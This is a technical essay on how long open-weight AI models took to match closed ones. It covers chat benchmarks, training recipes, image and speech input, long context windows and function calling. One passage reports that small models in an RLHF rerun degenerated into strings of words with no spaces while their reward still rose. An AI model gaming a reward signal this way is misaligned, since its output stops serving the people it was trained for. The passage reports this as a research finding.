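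The closed model's score can vary as well. Chen and colleagues list GPT-3.5 Turbo at 57.1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and count OpenChat-3.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, as the winner with 71.3. A year later, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, reported 74.3 for a newer version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same problems, a score that would have narrowly beaten OpenChat-3.5. Neither number is wrong, because the versions and prompts differed.

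The website Chatbot Arena compares models by blind vote, so the results don't depend on a fixed set of questions. A user puts one prompt to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer, and the site converts the votes into ratings on the Elo scale used in chess. A model with a 20-point lead is expected to win only about 53% of the votes, so models that close together are practically level. Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released in December 2023, is the strongest candidate for the first open-weight model to match GPT-3.5 Turbo there. That puts the interval at about 12 months. The date is less certain than the others in this comparison, because ratings shift as votes come in and the Arena listed several versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

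Arena voters could make the same mistake as the raters in the False Promise experiment, since nobody makes them check a fact before they vote. They do write their own prompts, though, and people often ask about things they know. A match on the Arena is good evidence that ordinary users were as happy with the open model, and weaker evidence that it knew as much. By the firm SemiAnalysis's composite of four knowledge, mathematics and programming benchmarks, open models closed the gap only with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, as Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*

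The belief that Chen and colleagues recorded in late 2023 therefore went out of date within weeks on one measure and within eight months on another. By November 2024, even the 8-billion-parameter version of Ai2's Tülu 3 averaged 65.1 across 12 benchmarks, against 64.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the 70-billion version averaged 76.2. The smaller model's 0.4-point lead means little, because Ai2 chose its training methods using those same benchmarks and had to estimate one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores and borrow another. These problems are too small to explain the larger model's 11.5-point lead.

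### An open recipe

Tülu 3 is more important for its recipe than for its scores. Ai2 published the weights, training data, code, evaluation tools and a long account of what it had tried, including methods that failed. Earlier recipes had existed since Alpaca, whose code was public at launch. Zephyr-β and Ai2's own Tülu 2, both from late 2023, went further and trained on preferences between answers. Lambert and colleagues judged that these earlier recipes gave good results on chat evaluations but fell behind in mathematics and in following precise instructions. The interval is about a year if only the method, data and code must be public, and two years if the resulting model must also be competitive.

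As of 20 November 2024, developers had not released the post-training data for any of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena.

Ai2's recipe differs from OpenAI's at almost every stage. It starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, whose pretraining data is not public, so the recipe is complete only for post-training. Supervised fine-tuning uses about 939,000 prompts, 72 times as many as InstructGPT's 13,000. AI systems, rather than contractors, supplied about 354,000 comparisons for the preference stage. Ai2 trained on them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which drops the separate reward model and adjusts the chat model to make each preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. It chose DPO over PPO for simplicity and cost. The last stage uses reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

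| Tülu 3 70B after each stage | Average of 12 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 (% won) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.6 | 26.3 | 53.7 |
| Preference training | 76.2 | 49.6 | 62.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 76.2 | 49.8 | 63.0 |

Nearly all of Tülu 3's gain after supervised fine-tuning came from training on preferences, and the gain was largest on evaluations where a judge compares answers. In this sense Tülu 3 reproduces the effect of human feedback without using much of it. It also relies on the kind of imitation that Gudibande and colleagues criticised, since OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote many of its training problems and solutions. This is consistent with their findings, because they had predicted that a group with an equally capable base model could easily copy another model's manner, and by 2024 the open base models were good enough.

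### A rerun of OpenAI's earlier work

Nobody can rerun ChatGPT's training without its data, so the best independent test of the method is a reproduction of an older project. In 2020 OpenAI used human feedback to teach models to summarise Reddit posts, and released the comparisons, the code and a model with 1.3 billion parameters. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, March 2024) rebuilt that pipeline. The team chose summaries because they are short, and are quicker to train on and easier to judge than the outputs of InstructGPT's broader tasks. Small coding choices could also upset InstructGPT's training.

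Huang and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with four random seeds each. As in OpenAI's work, larger models did better at every stage. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time, and the two larger sizes beat OpenAI's released model. The rerun confirms the trend but not the exact figures, since it used different base models and an AI judge instead of human raters.

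Even with the code, they had to guess some details of OpenAI's training. OpenAI had trained for a million rounds on a dataset of 116,722 posts, so they inferred that it had gone through the posts repeatedly. They list more than 20 details that matter. For instance, if the marker that ends a summary is also used to pad short texts, the model never learns to stop.

Two of the smallest models failed in the way the drift penalty is meant to prevent. Their drift from the starting model, measured as the average logarithm in the objective, reached about 50 and 85. With β at 0.05, the penalty subtracted roughly 2.5 and 4.3 points, but the reward more than offset it. Their summaries had become strings of words with no spaces between them, and GPT-3.5 preferred them to the human ones less than 20% of the time.

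This rerun came 16 months after ChatGPT and eight months before Tülu 3. It precedes Tülu 3 because it repeats a different recipe, which OpenAI published in 2020. No other group openly reproduced that recipe's main result for more than three years. Among chat models, Tülu 3 is the natural candidate for an independent rerun, but no second group is known to have retrained it from the published data and reported the same scores. The independent-rerun interval for chat is therefore censored at more than 46 months as of October 2026.

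## Image input

Vicuna, the open chat model trained on ChatGPT conversations, could read only text. Within three weeks of its release, researchers had turned it into LLaVA, a model that also answered questions about pictures. They could work that quickly because developers can add image input to a finished language model.

### How a language model reads a picture

Developers attach an image encoder to a language model. The encoder divides a picture into small patches and returns a vector, or list of numbers, for each. Many open projects use CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions and released in 2021. A language model cannot use CLIP's vectors directly, and developers have two main ways to make them usable.

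LLaVA uses an adapter. If the encoder turns a picture into the vectors z₁, …, zₙ, the adapter computes

hᵢ = g(zᵢ)

where g is a very small network whose outputs have the same length as the language model's own token vectors. The language model then reads h₁, …, hₙ followed by the user's question, as if the picture were a stretch of text. The LLaVA team first trained the adapter alone on captioned pictures. It then trained the adapter and the language model together on example conversations about pictures, the stage that *LLaRA* (2024), a later project that adapted LLaVA to control robots, built on.

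DeepMind's Flamingo uses cross-attention, in which new layers inserted between those of the language model let each token draw information from the picture. As Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) explain in *Flamingo*, each new layer has a gate:

output = x + tanh(α) · A(x, v)

Here x is the vector from the language model, v represents the picture's vectors, A is the new layer and α is a number that training adjusts. DeepMind started α at zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the combined model initially gave the same output as the text model, and training opened the gates only as far as pictures helped to predict the next word. Another new component reduced computation by compressing every picture, whatever its size, to 64 vectors.

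Both methods reuse the compute-intensive pretraining. DeepMind left its 70-billion-parameter language model unchanged and trained only the connecting parts, which brought the total to 80 billion. *What matters when building vision-language models* describes joining two pretrained networks as the usual practice, although developers can also train everything from scratch. The computation needed depends mostly on the amount of image data. Hugging Face used 512 graphics processors for 28 days, or about 344,000 processor-hours, to train its largest copy of Flamingo. LLaVA 1.5, an improved version from October 2023, took about a day on one machine with eight processors, less than a thousandth of the processor-hours.

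### Flamingo and its reproductions

DeepMind published the Flamingo paper in April 2022 but did not release the weights, data or code. Nobody outside the company could use the model, so the interval can only start from the paper's publication.

Flamingo accepts prompts that mix pictures and text in any order. Given several pictures with correct answers and then a new picture, it infers the task from the examples. With 32 examples, it beat the best specialised systems on 6 of 16 tasks, even though those systems had typically trained on thousands of times as many examples.

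*Announcing OpenFlamingo* (Awadalla and Gao, 2023) presented the first explicit reproduction of Flamingo on 28 March 2023, 11 months after the original paper. It joined CLIP to Meta's LLaMA 7B, and its licence allowed only non-commercial research (Willison, *28th March 2023*, 2023). It was still weaker than the original. With 32 examples it scored 84.5 on COCO, a benchmark that measures agreement with human captions, against 106.3 for the Flamingo model of the same size. Three months later the team released five better models built on freely licensed base models, described in *OpenFlamingo V2* (2023).

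Hugging Face reached the full 80 billion parameters with IDEFICS, announced on 22 August 2023 (*Introducing IDEFICS*, 2023), almost 16 months after the paper. The scores below are for prompts with 32 examples.

| Benchmark | Flamingo 9B | OpenFlamingo 9B | Flamingo 80B | IDEFICS 80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (captions) | 106.3 | 99.5 | 113.8 | 116.6 |
| Flickr30K (captions) | 72.8 | 61.3 | 75.4 | 81.1 |
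| VQAv2 (questions about photos) | 60.4 | 53.3 | 67.6 | 65.9 |
| OK-VQA (questions needing outside knowledge) | 51.0 | 42.4 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| TextVQA (reading text in photos) | 32.6 | 23.8 | 37.9 | 36.7 |
| VizWiz (photos taken by blind people) | 44.0 | 44.0 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| HatefulMemes (spotting hateful memes) | 63.5 | 53.8 | 70.0 | 52.5 |

*OBELICS* (2023), Hugging Face's paper, reports that IDEFICS matched or beat Flamingo on four of eight tasks. The COCO win is doubtful because one of the training datasets contained COCO, as the company acknowledged on the model's download page, *IDEFICS*. On HatefulMemes, IDEFICS scored barely above the 50 expected from guessing. It is fair to say that IDEFICS matches Flamingo on captions and most kinds of question, but it does not pass the score-match test on all eight tasks.

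OpenFlamingo was further behind, with models that averaged 80 to 89% of Flamingo's performance (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023). The 9-billion-parameter version narrowly beat Flamingo on COCO and VQAv2 when the prompt contained no solved examples with pictures, but it fell behind as the team added examples. They suspected this was because a typical web page in the training data had only two pictures, which gave the model little practice at comparing many.

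OpenFlamingo inserts a marker into the text wherever a picture belongs. In the two 4-billion-parameter models, technical problems led the team to leave the vector for that marker at its random starting value, which probably hurt performance. When they did the same with a tiny model, its VQAv2 score without examples fell from 17.6 to 5.5.

DeepMind had described its architecture well enough for others to copy, but its training data were private. The most important part was 43 million web pages with the pictures in their original places. Hugging Face had to build a substitute, OBELICS, by filtering 41 billion documents down to 141 million, which contained 353 million pictures. A model trained on OBELICS needed about a tenth as many pictures to reach a given score as one trained on separate picture-caption pairs.

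Hugging Face started work on IDEFICS in March 2023 and released it in August, according to Latent Space's *How to train your own Large Multimodal Model*. As with OPT-175B, most of the interval had passed before the project began, probably in part because LLaMA, the language model inside IDEFICS, came out only in February 2023.

### GPT-4's two start dates

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and showed it explaining pictures, but customers could send it only text. ChatGPT subscribers got image input from 25 September. LLaVA came out on 17 April, so its working-version interval is about one month measured from the announcement and about minus five months measured from general access.

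| Test | Open artefact | Released | Months from announcement | Months from ChatGPT access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working version, short answers about one picture | BLIP-2 (Salesforce) | January 2023 | –1 | –8 |
| Working version, conversation about a picture | LLaVA | April 2023 | 1 | –5 |
| Score match, MMMU (near tie) | InternVL2 (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | July 2024 | 16 | 9 |
| Score match, MMMU (clear) | Qwen2-VL 72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 18 | 12 |
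| Open recipe | LLaVA | April 2023 | 1 | –5 |
| Open recipe with a competitive model | Molmo (Ai2) | December 2024 | 21 | 14 |
| Independent rerun | Retrained LLaVA 1.5 | February 2024 | 11 | 5 |

Open developers were ahead if the interval is measured from when users got access to image input. Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, started accepting pictures in July 2023. Counting from that date would shorten LLaVA's lead to three months.

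Although the interval is negative, LLaVA depended partly on OpenAI's work. Its developers knew what GPT-4 could do with pictures, used the same kind of question in some of their demonstrations, and relied on GPT-4 directly. But the method of joining the two networks came from published research, including Flamingo, and BLIP-2, an open model, could already answer simple questions about a picture before OpenAI's announcement. LLaVA's contribution was to make such a model follow instructions and hold a conversation.

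### Training data written by a model that could not see

To train LLaVA, its developers needed many examples of an assistant talking about pictures. No publicly available model could do this, so they could not train on such a model's outputs, as Alpaca's developers had done with text-davinci-003. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), by researchers from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Microsoft and Columbia University, describes how they used the text-only version of GPT-4 instead.

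GPT-4 received the labels that people had already made for photographs, but not the photographs themselves. According to *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023), the labels were captions and bounding boxes, which are the coordinates of a rectangle around each object. For example, from a caption about a dog in a kitchen and a box in the lower left corner, GPT-4 can work out that the dog is on the left and write a question and answer about it. The choice of GPT-4 mattered because ChatGPT handled the coordinates badly.

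GPT-4 wrote 158,000 examples, consisting of conversations, detailed descriptions and questions that require inferences about a scene. LLaVA was then trained on the real photographs paired with this text.

The examples could be only as detailed as the labels. If the labels left out a dog's collar, GPT-4 could not write a question about it, and any detail it guessed wrong became an error in the training data. *To See is to Believe* (November 2023) argued that this limited how much visual detail such models could learn to recognize, and used GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 with image input, to write new examples from the pictures themselves. It appeared within two months of GPT-4V's arrival in ChatGPT.

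LLaVA's headline result was 85.1% of GPT-4's score on a test that LLaVA's developers had generated, but the GPT-4 in that comparison was again the text-only model, working from labels. GPT-4 also graded the answers. The result shows that LLaVA could give plausible answers about ordinary scenes, but it is weak evidence of how LLaVA would have compared with GPT-4V.

### Matching GPT-4V on MMMU

MMMU is a benchmark of about 11,500 university-level questions in 30 subjects that involve interpreting material such as circuit diagrams, chemical structures and sheet music. It was released in November 2023, two months after GPT-4V reached ChatGPT, so GPT-4V has no MMMU score from its launch. The MMMU paper reported that GPT-4V scored 56.8% on the 900 public validation questions. The best open models at the time answered only about a third of MMMU correctly.

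The 76-billion-parameter version of InternVL2 matched GPT-4V in July 2024. It scored 55.2% with its developers' own evaluation software and 58.2% with another package. A score on 900 questions has a standard error of about 1.7 points from chance alone, so both results are ties with GPT-4V. Qwen2-VL 72B, whose weights Alibaba published in September 2024, was clearly ahead at 64.5%. Open models therefore took between 9 and 12 months to match GPT-4V after ChatGPT users got access to it, similar to the 12 months that open chat models took to match GPT-3.5 Turbo in users' votes.

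Qwen2-VL scored higher than the system that introduced image input to ChatGPT but lower than GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT users had by then. GPT-4o was released in May 2024 and scored 69.1%.

### An open recipe without a closed teacher

LLaVA passed the open-recipe test on the day of its release because its developers published the data, model and code. In February 2024, a Stanford-led team reported that it had retrained LLaVA 1.5 from the published data and obtained similar scores. This is the clearest independent rerun of any technique discussed so far. However, LLaVA was much weaker than GPT-4V, and its recipe depended on text written by GPT-4.

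This dependence was widespread. When Hugging Face tuned IDEFICS for conversation, it used seven instruction datasets, including LLaVA's, and noted that ChatGPT or GPT-4 had contributed to all of them. An outsider could repeat the training with the published files but could not have produced those files without OpenAI's models.

Ai2 set out to avoid this with Molmo, whose weights it released in September 2024. For the main part of its training data, PixMo, it asked people to describe pictures aloud for 60 to 90 seconds, because people say more than they type and cannot easily paste in a chatbot's answer. This produced detailed descriptions of about 712,000 pictures. Ai2 used no closed model with image input to create any of PixMo, although it used text-only models for some parts, such as code for drawing charts.

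The largest Molmo, with 72 billion parameters, scored 54.1% on MMMU, slightly below GPT-4V, but ranked second to GPT-4o in Ai2's own comparison by human raters. Ai2 had released the complete data and training code by December 2024, when the open-recipe interval ends. Some components remained closed, because Alibaba has not published the training data for the language model in the largest Molmo, and OpenAI has not published the data for CLIP, which the main versions use.

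### Speech

As with image input, OpenAI demonstrated native speech months before releasing it widely. Earlier voice assistants usually transcribed the user's words, sent the text to a language model and read out its reply, which lost the speaker's tone and caused delays. On 13 May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o handling sound directly, but it did not open the new voice mode to paying subscribers in general until 24 September.

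Kyutai, a research laboratory in Paris, published the weights of its speech model Moshi on 18 September. The working-version interval is four months measured from the announcement and minus six days measured from general access, which came after Moshi's release. Moshi could listen and talk at the same time, but it had only about 7 billion parameters and knew far less than GPT-4o. In March 2025, ten months after OpenAI's demonstration, Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model of similar size that combined speech with text, pictures and video.

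### Open models in 2026

Open developers have not kept that early lead. In September 2026 Epoch AI published a test based on IKEA furniture. Its staff assembled three pieces, made some mistakes on purpose and took 60 photographs during assembly. A model receives a photograph, the official manual, a tool for enlarging images and a Python interpreter. It must decide whether the assembly is correct and, if not, name the faulty step and describe the mistake. According to Xataka's *Tenemos un nuevo "benchmark" para la IA*, Epoch AI sometimes kept building after a mistake, so the error was not always in the last visible step.

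The best score rose from 28%, by Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, to 80%, by GPT-6 Astra ten months later. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trailed the frontier by about seven months, compared with about 4.4 months in overall capability, according to IT之家's *让 AI 学会“挑刺”*. The same article reports that two popular open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, do not accept images.

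The seven-month figure is rough because it is based on only sixty photographs of three builds. The top score rose by about five points a month on average, and three photographs are worth five points, so a few lucky answers could move the estimate by a month. Epoch AI itself cautioned, as quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini*, that the results may not carry over to other physical tasks. Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen models tended to report mistakes in correctly built furniture, while earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic often missed real ones.

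## Long context windows

The interval for long context windows depends on whether a model only has to accept a long text or also has to use it well. Open developers released models that accept 128,000, 200,000 and 1 million tokens slightly before the leading companies did, but they took roughly six to eight months to release models that answered well at the lengths closed models could handle.

### Why the window has a limit

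A context window has to hold the prompt, the earlier turns of a conversation, and the answer so far. Meta's original LLaMA models had a context window of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words.

One limit on context length is the computation and memory needed for attention, the operation that lets a language model use earlier text. For each token, the model computes a score against every earlier token and takes more information from those with high scores. A text of n tokens needs about n²/2 scores, so a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many. The model also keeps data about every earlier token in memory. For Llama 2 7B, this is about half a megabyte per token, so 128,000 tokens take about 67 gigabytes, five times as much as the model's weights.

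The other limit is position encoding. Attention on its own ignores word order, so developers add each token's position to the vectors that the network compares. LLaMA and many later open models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which splits each vector into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane and rotates it. For a token at position m, pair j turns by the angle

m · θⱼ, where θⱼ = 10000^(−2j/d)

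and d is the length of the vector. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by about a ten-thousandth of a radian. The score for two tokens then depends on how far apart they are, and their absolute positions cancel out.

This should let a model read texts longer than those it trained on, but in practice it fails badly. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues at Meta (2023) measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. LLaMA 7B's perplexity on books rose from about 7 at 2,048 tokens to more than 1,000 at 4,096. At that level, a model cannot answer a question at position 3,000 even if the relevant fact is at position 2,900. Chen and colleagues explained that training keeps the scores small only for distances that occur in the training texts, and that the same combination of rotations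 can produce very large scores at longer distances.

### Stretching rotary position encoding

Position interpolation, the solution that Chen and colleagues proposed, squeezes the new positions into the old range. If L is the original window, L′ is the longer one and f(x, m) rotates vector x for position m, the model uses

f′(x, m) = f(x, mL/L′)

To extend LLaMA from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens, the formula divides each position by 16, so position 32,000 becomes 2,000 and position 1 becomes one sixteenth. Fractional positions work because a rotation can take any angle. The model needs some further training to adapt to the finer spacing, but 1,000 steps were enough. Without this interpolation, more than 10,000 steps of training on longer texts only raised the effective window from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens. A blogger known as kaiokendev had published the same idea shortly before Meta did.

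Interpolation slows every rotation by the same factor, including the fast ones that distinguish neighbouring tokens. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, argued that this loss of fine detail made models deteriorate once developers stretched the window more than about eightfold. Meta had reported good results at sixteenfold, so the exact limit is uncertain. YaRN changes each pair's speed separately. If s = L′/L, the new speed is

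θ′ = (1 − γ) · θ/s + γ · θ

where γ depends on how many full turns the pair makes within the original window. For LLaMA models, γ is 0 below one turn, 1 above 32 turns, and rises in a straight line in between. The fast pairs keep their old speed, while the slow pairs, which carry information about a token's rough location in the whole text, slow down as in Meta's method. YaRN also multiplies the vectors that attention compares by 0.1 ln(s) + 1, which concentrates attention on the highest-scoring tokens. For a 32-fold extension this factor is about 1.35.

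With this method, Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2 7B from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens in 600 training steps. This took 384 GPU-hours, or less than $800 at $2 an hour. They trained only on stretches of 64,000 tokens, yet the model predicted text well at 128,000. Its score on MMLU, the exam benchmark, fell slightly, from 43.8 to 41.7. Peng and colleagues published their code and trained on a public collection of old books, so the extension step passes the open-recipe test less than four months after Anthropic announced its 100,000-token window. The recipe does not cover Llama 2 itself, whose pretraining data Meta has kept private.

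### Intervals by advertised length

On the working-version test, an open model passes if it accepts a text as long as the closed system does.

| Length | Closed system, date announced | First open-weight model | Months from announcement | Months from general access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | GPT-4 32K, March 2023 | MPT-7B-StoryWriter (MosaicML), May 2023 | 2 | –2 |
| 100,000 | Claude, May 2023 | Code Llama (Meta), August 2023 | 3 | 1 |
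| 128,000 | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | YaRN Llama 2, August 2023 | –2 | –2 |
| 200,000 | Claude 2.1, November 2023 | Yi-34B-200K (01.AI), November 2023 | –0.5 | –0.5 |
| 1 million | Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Large World Model (UC Berkeley), February 2024 | –0.1 | –2 |

The two columns of intervals differ because companies often gave long windows to selected customers first. OpenAI never offered the 32K version of GPT-4 widely. The public could first use a window that long in July 2023, when Anthropic opened Claude to anyone in the United States and Britain. Google opened Gemini 1.5 Pro to developers in general in April 2024, two months after announcing it.

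These early open models were mostly small or specialised. MosaicML's StoryWriter was for fiction, Code Llama was for programming, and YaRN Llama 2 was a base model that continued text. The intervals are much longer if the open model must also be a strong general assistant. Llama 3.1 brought a 128,000-token window to Meta's largest model in July 2024, more than eight months after GPT-4 Turbo. MiniMax-01, a Chinese model with 456 billion parameters, accepted 4 million tokens in January 2025, 11 months after Google announced 1 million. In the same month, Alibaba released Qwen2.5-1M, two smaller models with 1-million-token windows.

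Advertised context length no longer distinguishes open from closed models. Meta claimed 10 million tokens for Llama 4 Scout in April 2025, and DeepSeek's V4 models from April 2026 accept 1 million. Some developers have also changed the attention mechanism. MiniMax-01 uses linear attention in most of its layers. Linear attention keeps a running summary instead of comparing every pair of tokens, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), Moonshot AI chose a similar hybrid for Kimi K3 to make long agent tasks efficient.

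### Needle tests and RULER

Developers usually support their claims about long context windows with a needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence in a long text and asks the model to retrieve it. Anthropic ran an informal version by altering one line of *The Great Gatsby*. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *One Thousand and One Pairs* that the test is easy because the hidden sentence is unrelated to the text around it. The question also usually repeats words from the sentence, so the model only has to find the matching words and can ignore the rest of the text.

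*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is a harder set of 13 tasks at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Some add decoy needles or ask for several needles at once. Others ask the model to find the most frequent words, answer questions from mostly irrelevant documents, or follow a chain of variables. In a variable task, the text may contain the scattered lines X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2, and the model must list every variable equal to 12345.

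RULER defines a model's effective length as the longest tested length at which its average accuracy exceeds 85.6%, the score of Llama 2 7B at 4,000 tokens. All 17 models tested had claimed context lengths of at least 32,000 tokens, and ten exceeded 85.6% at 32,000.

| Model | Advertised length | Effective length | Accuracy at 32K (%) | At 64K | At 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (closed) | 1 million | Over 128K | 95.9 | 95.9 | 94.4 |
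| GPT-4 Turbo (closed) | 128K | 64K | 93.2 | 87.0 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128K | 64K | 94.8 | 88.4 | 66.6 |
| GLM-4 9B | 1 million | 64K | 89.9 | 86.7 | 83.1 |
| Yi-34B-200K | 200K | 32K | 87.5 | 83.2 | 77.3 |
| Large World Model 7B | 1 million | Under 4K | 69.1 | 68.1 | 65.0 |

The Large World Model had matched Gemini's advertised window of a million tokens, but it fell short of the threshold even at 4,000. Its accuracy declined slowly with length, so much of the problem was that the 7-billion-parameter model was weak even at short lengths. Yi-34B-200K found simple needles almost perfectly, but when it had to list common words in a text of 128,000 tokens, more than 80% of its answers copied the worked example in the prompt. It did not do this with short texts.

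### Intervals by usable length

None of the intervals is negative when measured by effective length. The table compares both tests, counting from the date the company announced the closed system.

| Length | Closed system | First open model to accept it | Months | First open model to use it well | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | GPT-4 32K, March 2023 | StoryWriter | 2 | Yi-34B-200K, November 2023 | 8 |
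| 64,000 | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | StoryWriter | –6 | GLM-4 9B, June 2024 | 7 |
| 128,000 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | YaRN Llama 2 | –6 | Jamba 1.5 (AI21 Labs), August 2024 | 6 |

No open model tested in the RULER paper passed at 128,000 tokens. Jamba 1.5, an open-weight model from AI21 Labs, passed at that length according to the company's own figures, which are weaker evidence than an outside test. The interval before Jamba 1.5's release shortens to a little over four months if it is counted from April 2024, when Gemini 1.5 Pro became available to developers in general.

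The 32,000-token row also rests on an assumption, because Hsieh and colleagues did not test the original GPT-4 32K. They did not test any Claude model either. If Claude could already use 64,000 tokens well in May 2023, the interval at that length would be 13 months.

The threshold matters at least as much. If it were 80% instead of 85.6%, Yi-34B-200K would pass at 64,000 tokens, and because 01.AI released it on the same day as GPT-4 Turbo, the interval would fall from seven months to zero. At 128,000 tokens, the lower threshold would make GLM-4 9B the first open model to pass, but GPT-4 Turbo would pass too, moving the start date back to November 2023 and making the interval seven months. Open models certainly fell well short of their advertised lengths, but the interval depends on a cut-off that nobody can derive from what users need. The team warned that it could not check how well its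 artificial tasks predict performance on real ones.

### Open and closed models in late 2026

Open models have largely caught up on plain recall at moderate context lengths. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) found that strong open-weight models scored above 90% on recall tasks at 128,000 tokens, while the closed models it tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, scored almost the maximum at 512,000. Recall also varies among closed models. On MRCR, which tests whether a model can reproduce one particular reply from a long conversation, *From BERT to Frontier Agents* lists Sol at 91.5% and Luna, OpenAI's budget model, at 41.3%.

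Recall becomes much harder when the question and the hidden sentence share no words, as in the NoLiMa test. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the hidden sentence places Yuki next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, got 36.7% right at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000, according to *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026). Adjusting the rotary encoding to suit the question raised the 32,000-token score to 29.1%, which suggests that position encoding causes part of the loss.

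*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) compares open and closed models. Each model must find the one run of five adjacent words that meets a condition in a list of random words about 128,000 tokens long. The scores below are the percentage of 100 lists on which each model succeeded, with the closed models at high reasoning effort.

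| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GLM-5.1 (open) | MiniMax 2.7 (open) | Qwen 3.5 397B (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word matches a spelling pattern | 87 | 95 | 93 | 76 | 50 | 45 |
| The words are in alphabetical order | 97 | 62 | 43 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Alphabetical, with eight near-misses scattered through the list | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alphabetical, with the near-misses next to the answer | 98 | 70 | 64 | 2 | 10 | 0 |

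The open models come fairly close to the frontier models when they can check each word separately, but fall far behind when they have to compare neighbouring words. Every model fails on scattered near-misses, so that row can't be used to measure the gap.

The test partly measures reasoning. Without reasoning, Opus 4.6 scored 25% on the plain alphabetical task and GPT-5.4 scored 2%, which was lower than two of the open models. Every model was also limited to 16,000 output tokens, and most failures came from reaching that limit. When Jain and Velingker gave GPT-5.4 128,000 tokens, its score rose from 62% to 92%. The open models sometimes found the right place and then repeated the same line until the limit, or copied out long stretches of the list. A higher limit might help them, but better control of their reasoning probably would too. No open model matched Opus 4.6 on the alphabetical task,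 but the comparison dates from July 2026, a month before GLM-5.3 appeared. The interval on this test may therefore still be running, or it may have ended without being measured.

Agents show the same gap in more practical work. *LOCA-bench* (2026) gives agents the same kind of task while lengthening the description of the environment. At 8,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 and open models such as GLM-4.7 performed similarly, and most models exceeded 70% accuracy. The gap opened at around 32,000 tokens, and at longer lengths the leading closed models were two to three times as accurate. DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception among open models and stayed competitive up to 64,000 tokens. A company could therefore use an open model with little loss for an agent that reads short files, but not for one that works through a large archive.

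Neither open nor closed models do well on some long tasks. In one LEAPS task, the model reads a long series of swaps between cups and must say where the balls ended up. In another, it must keep count of piles of coins. A person with pen and paper could solve both perfectly, but leading closed models often did no better than a simple guess, even though they found facts in texts of the same length almost without error. Yen and colleagues told the models not to write code, which would make these tasks easy, so the results show only what models can do by reading. Extra reasoning did not solve the problem. Some open models listed every swap until they ran out of output, and reasoning models often did worse than the base models they were trained from.

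Long windows also remain harder to find in fully open models. *Staying on Task* (2026) tested eight open-weight models on texts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that accuracy fell as length increased. Seven completed the full range, but Ai2's fully open Olmo 3.1 32B stopped at 32,000 tokens because its window was too short for the longer texts.

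## Function calling

Open-weight models took six to eight months to match the version of GPT-4 with which OpenAI introduced function calling. Open developers were more than a year ahead in one part of the technique, guaranteeing that a model's output is valid.

### A worked exchange

Suppose a user asks an assistant about the weather in Boston and San Francisco. The developer has already described a function called get_current_weather in a schema, a formal description of the data that the function accepts. The schema has a required text field for the location and an optional field for the unit, which must be "celsius" or "fahrenheit". The program sends the schema to the model along with the question, and the model returns two structured calls. The first is

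`{"name": "get_current_weather", "arguments": {"location": "Boston, MA"}}`

and the second differs only in the city. So far the model has looked nothing up. The program reads the calls, queries a weather service twice and passes back, say, 12 °C and 17 °C. The model then uses these figures to write an ordinary sentence for the user. UC Berkeley's *Gorilla OpenFunctions v2* demonstrates an open model with the same request.

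Function calling requires a model to choose the right call and write it in valid syntax. To choose the call, the model has to decide whether any function fits, which one, and what values to pass. The syntax has to be valid because the program will reject a call with a missing bracket or a unit of "kelvin". A model can do either without the other. For example, the call above is valid but wrong if the user meant Boston in Lincolnshire. OpenAI fine-tuned its models for both, but ordinary software can guarantee the syntax without any training.

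### Work before June 2023

OpenAI released function calling on 13 June 2023. Any API customer could use it that day with GPT-3.5 Turbo, although GPT-4 still had a waiting list. OpenAI had been testing plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services, with selected users since March.

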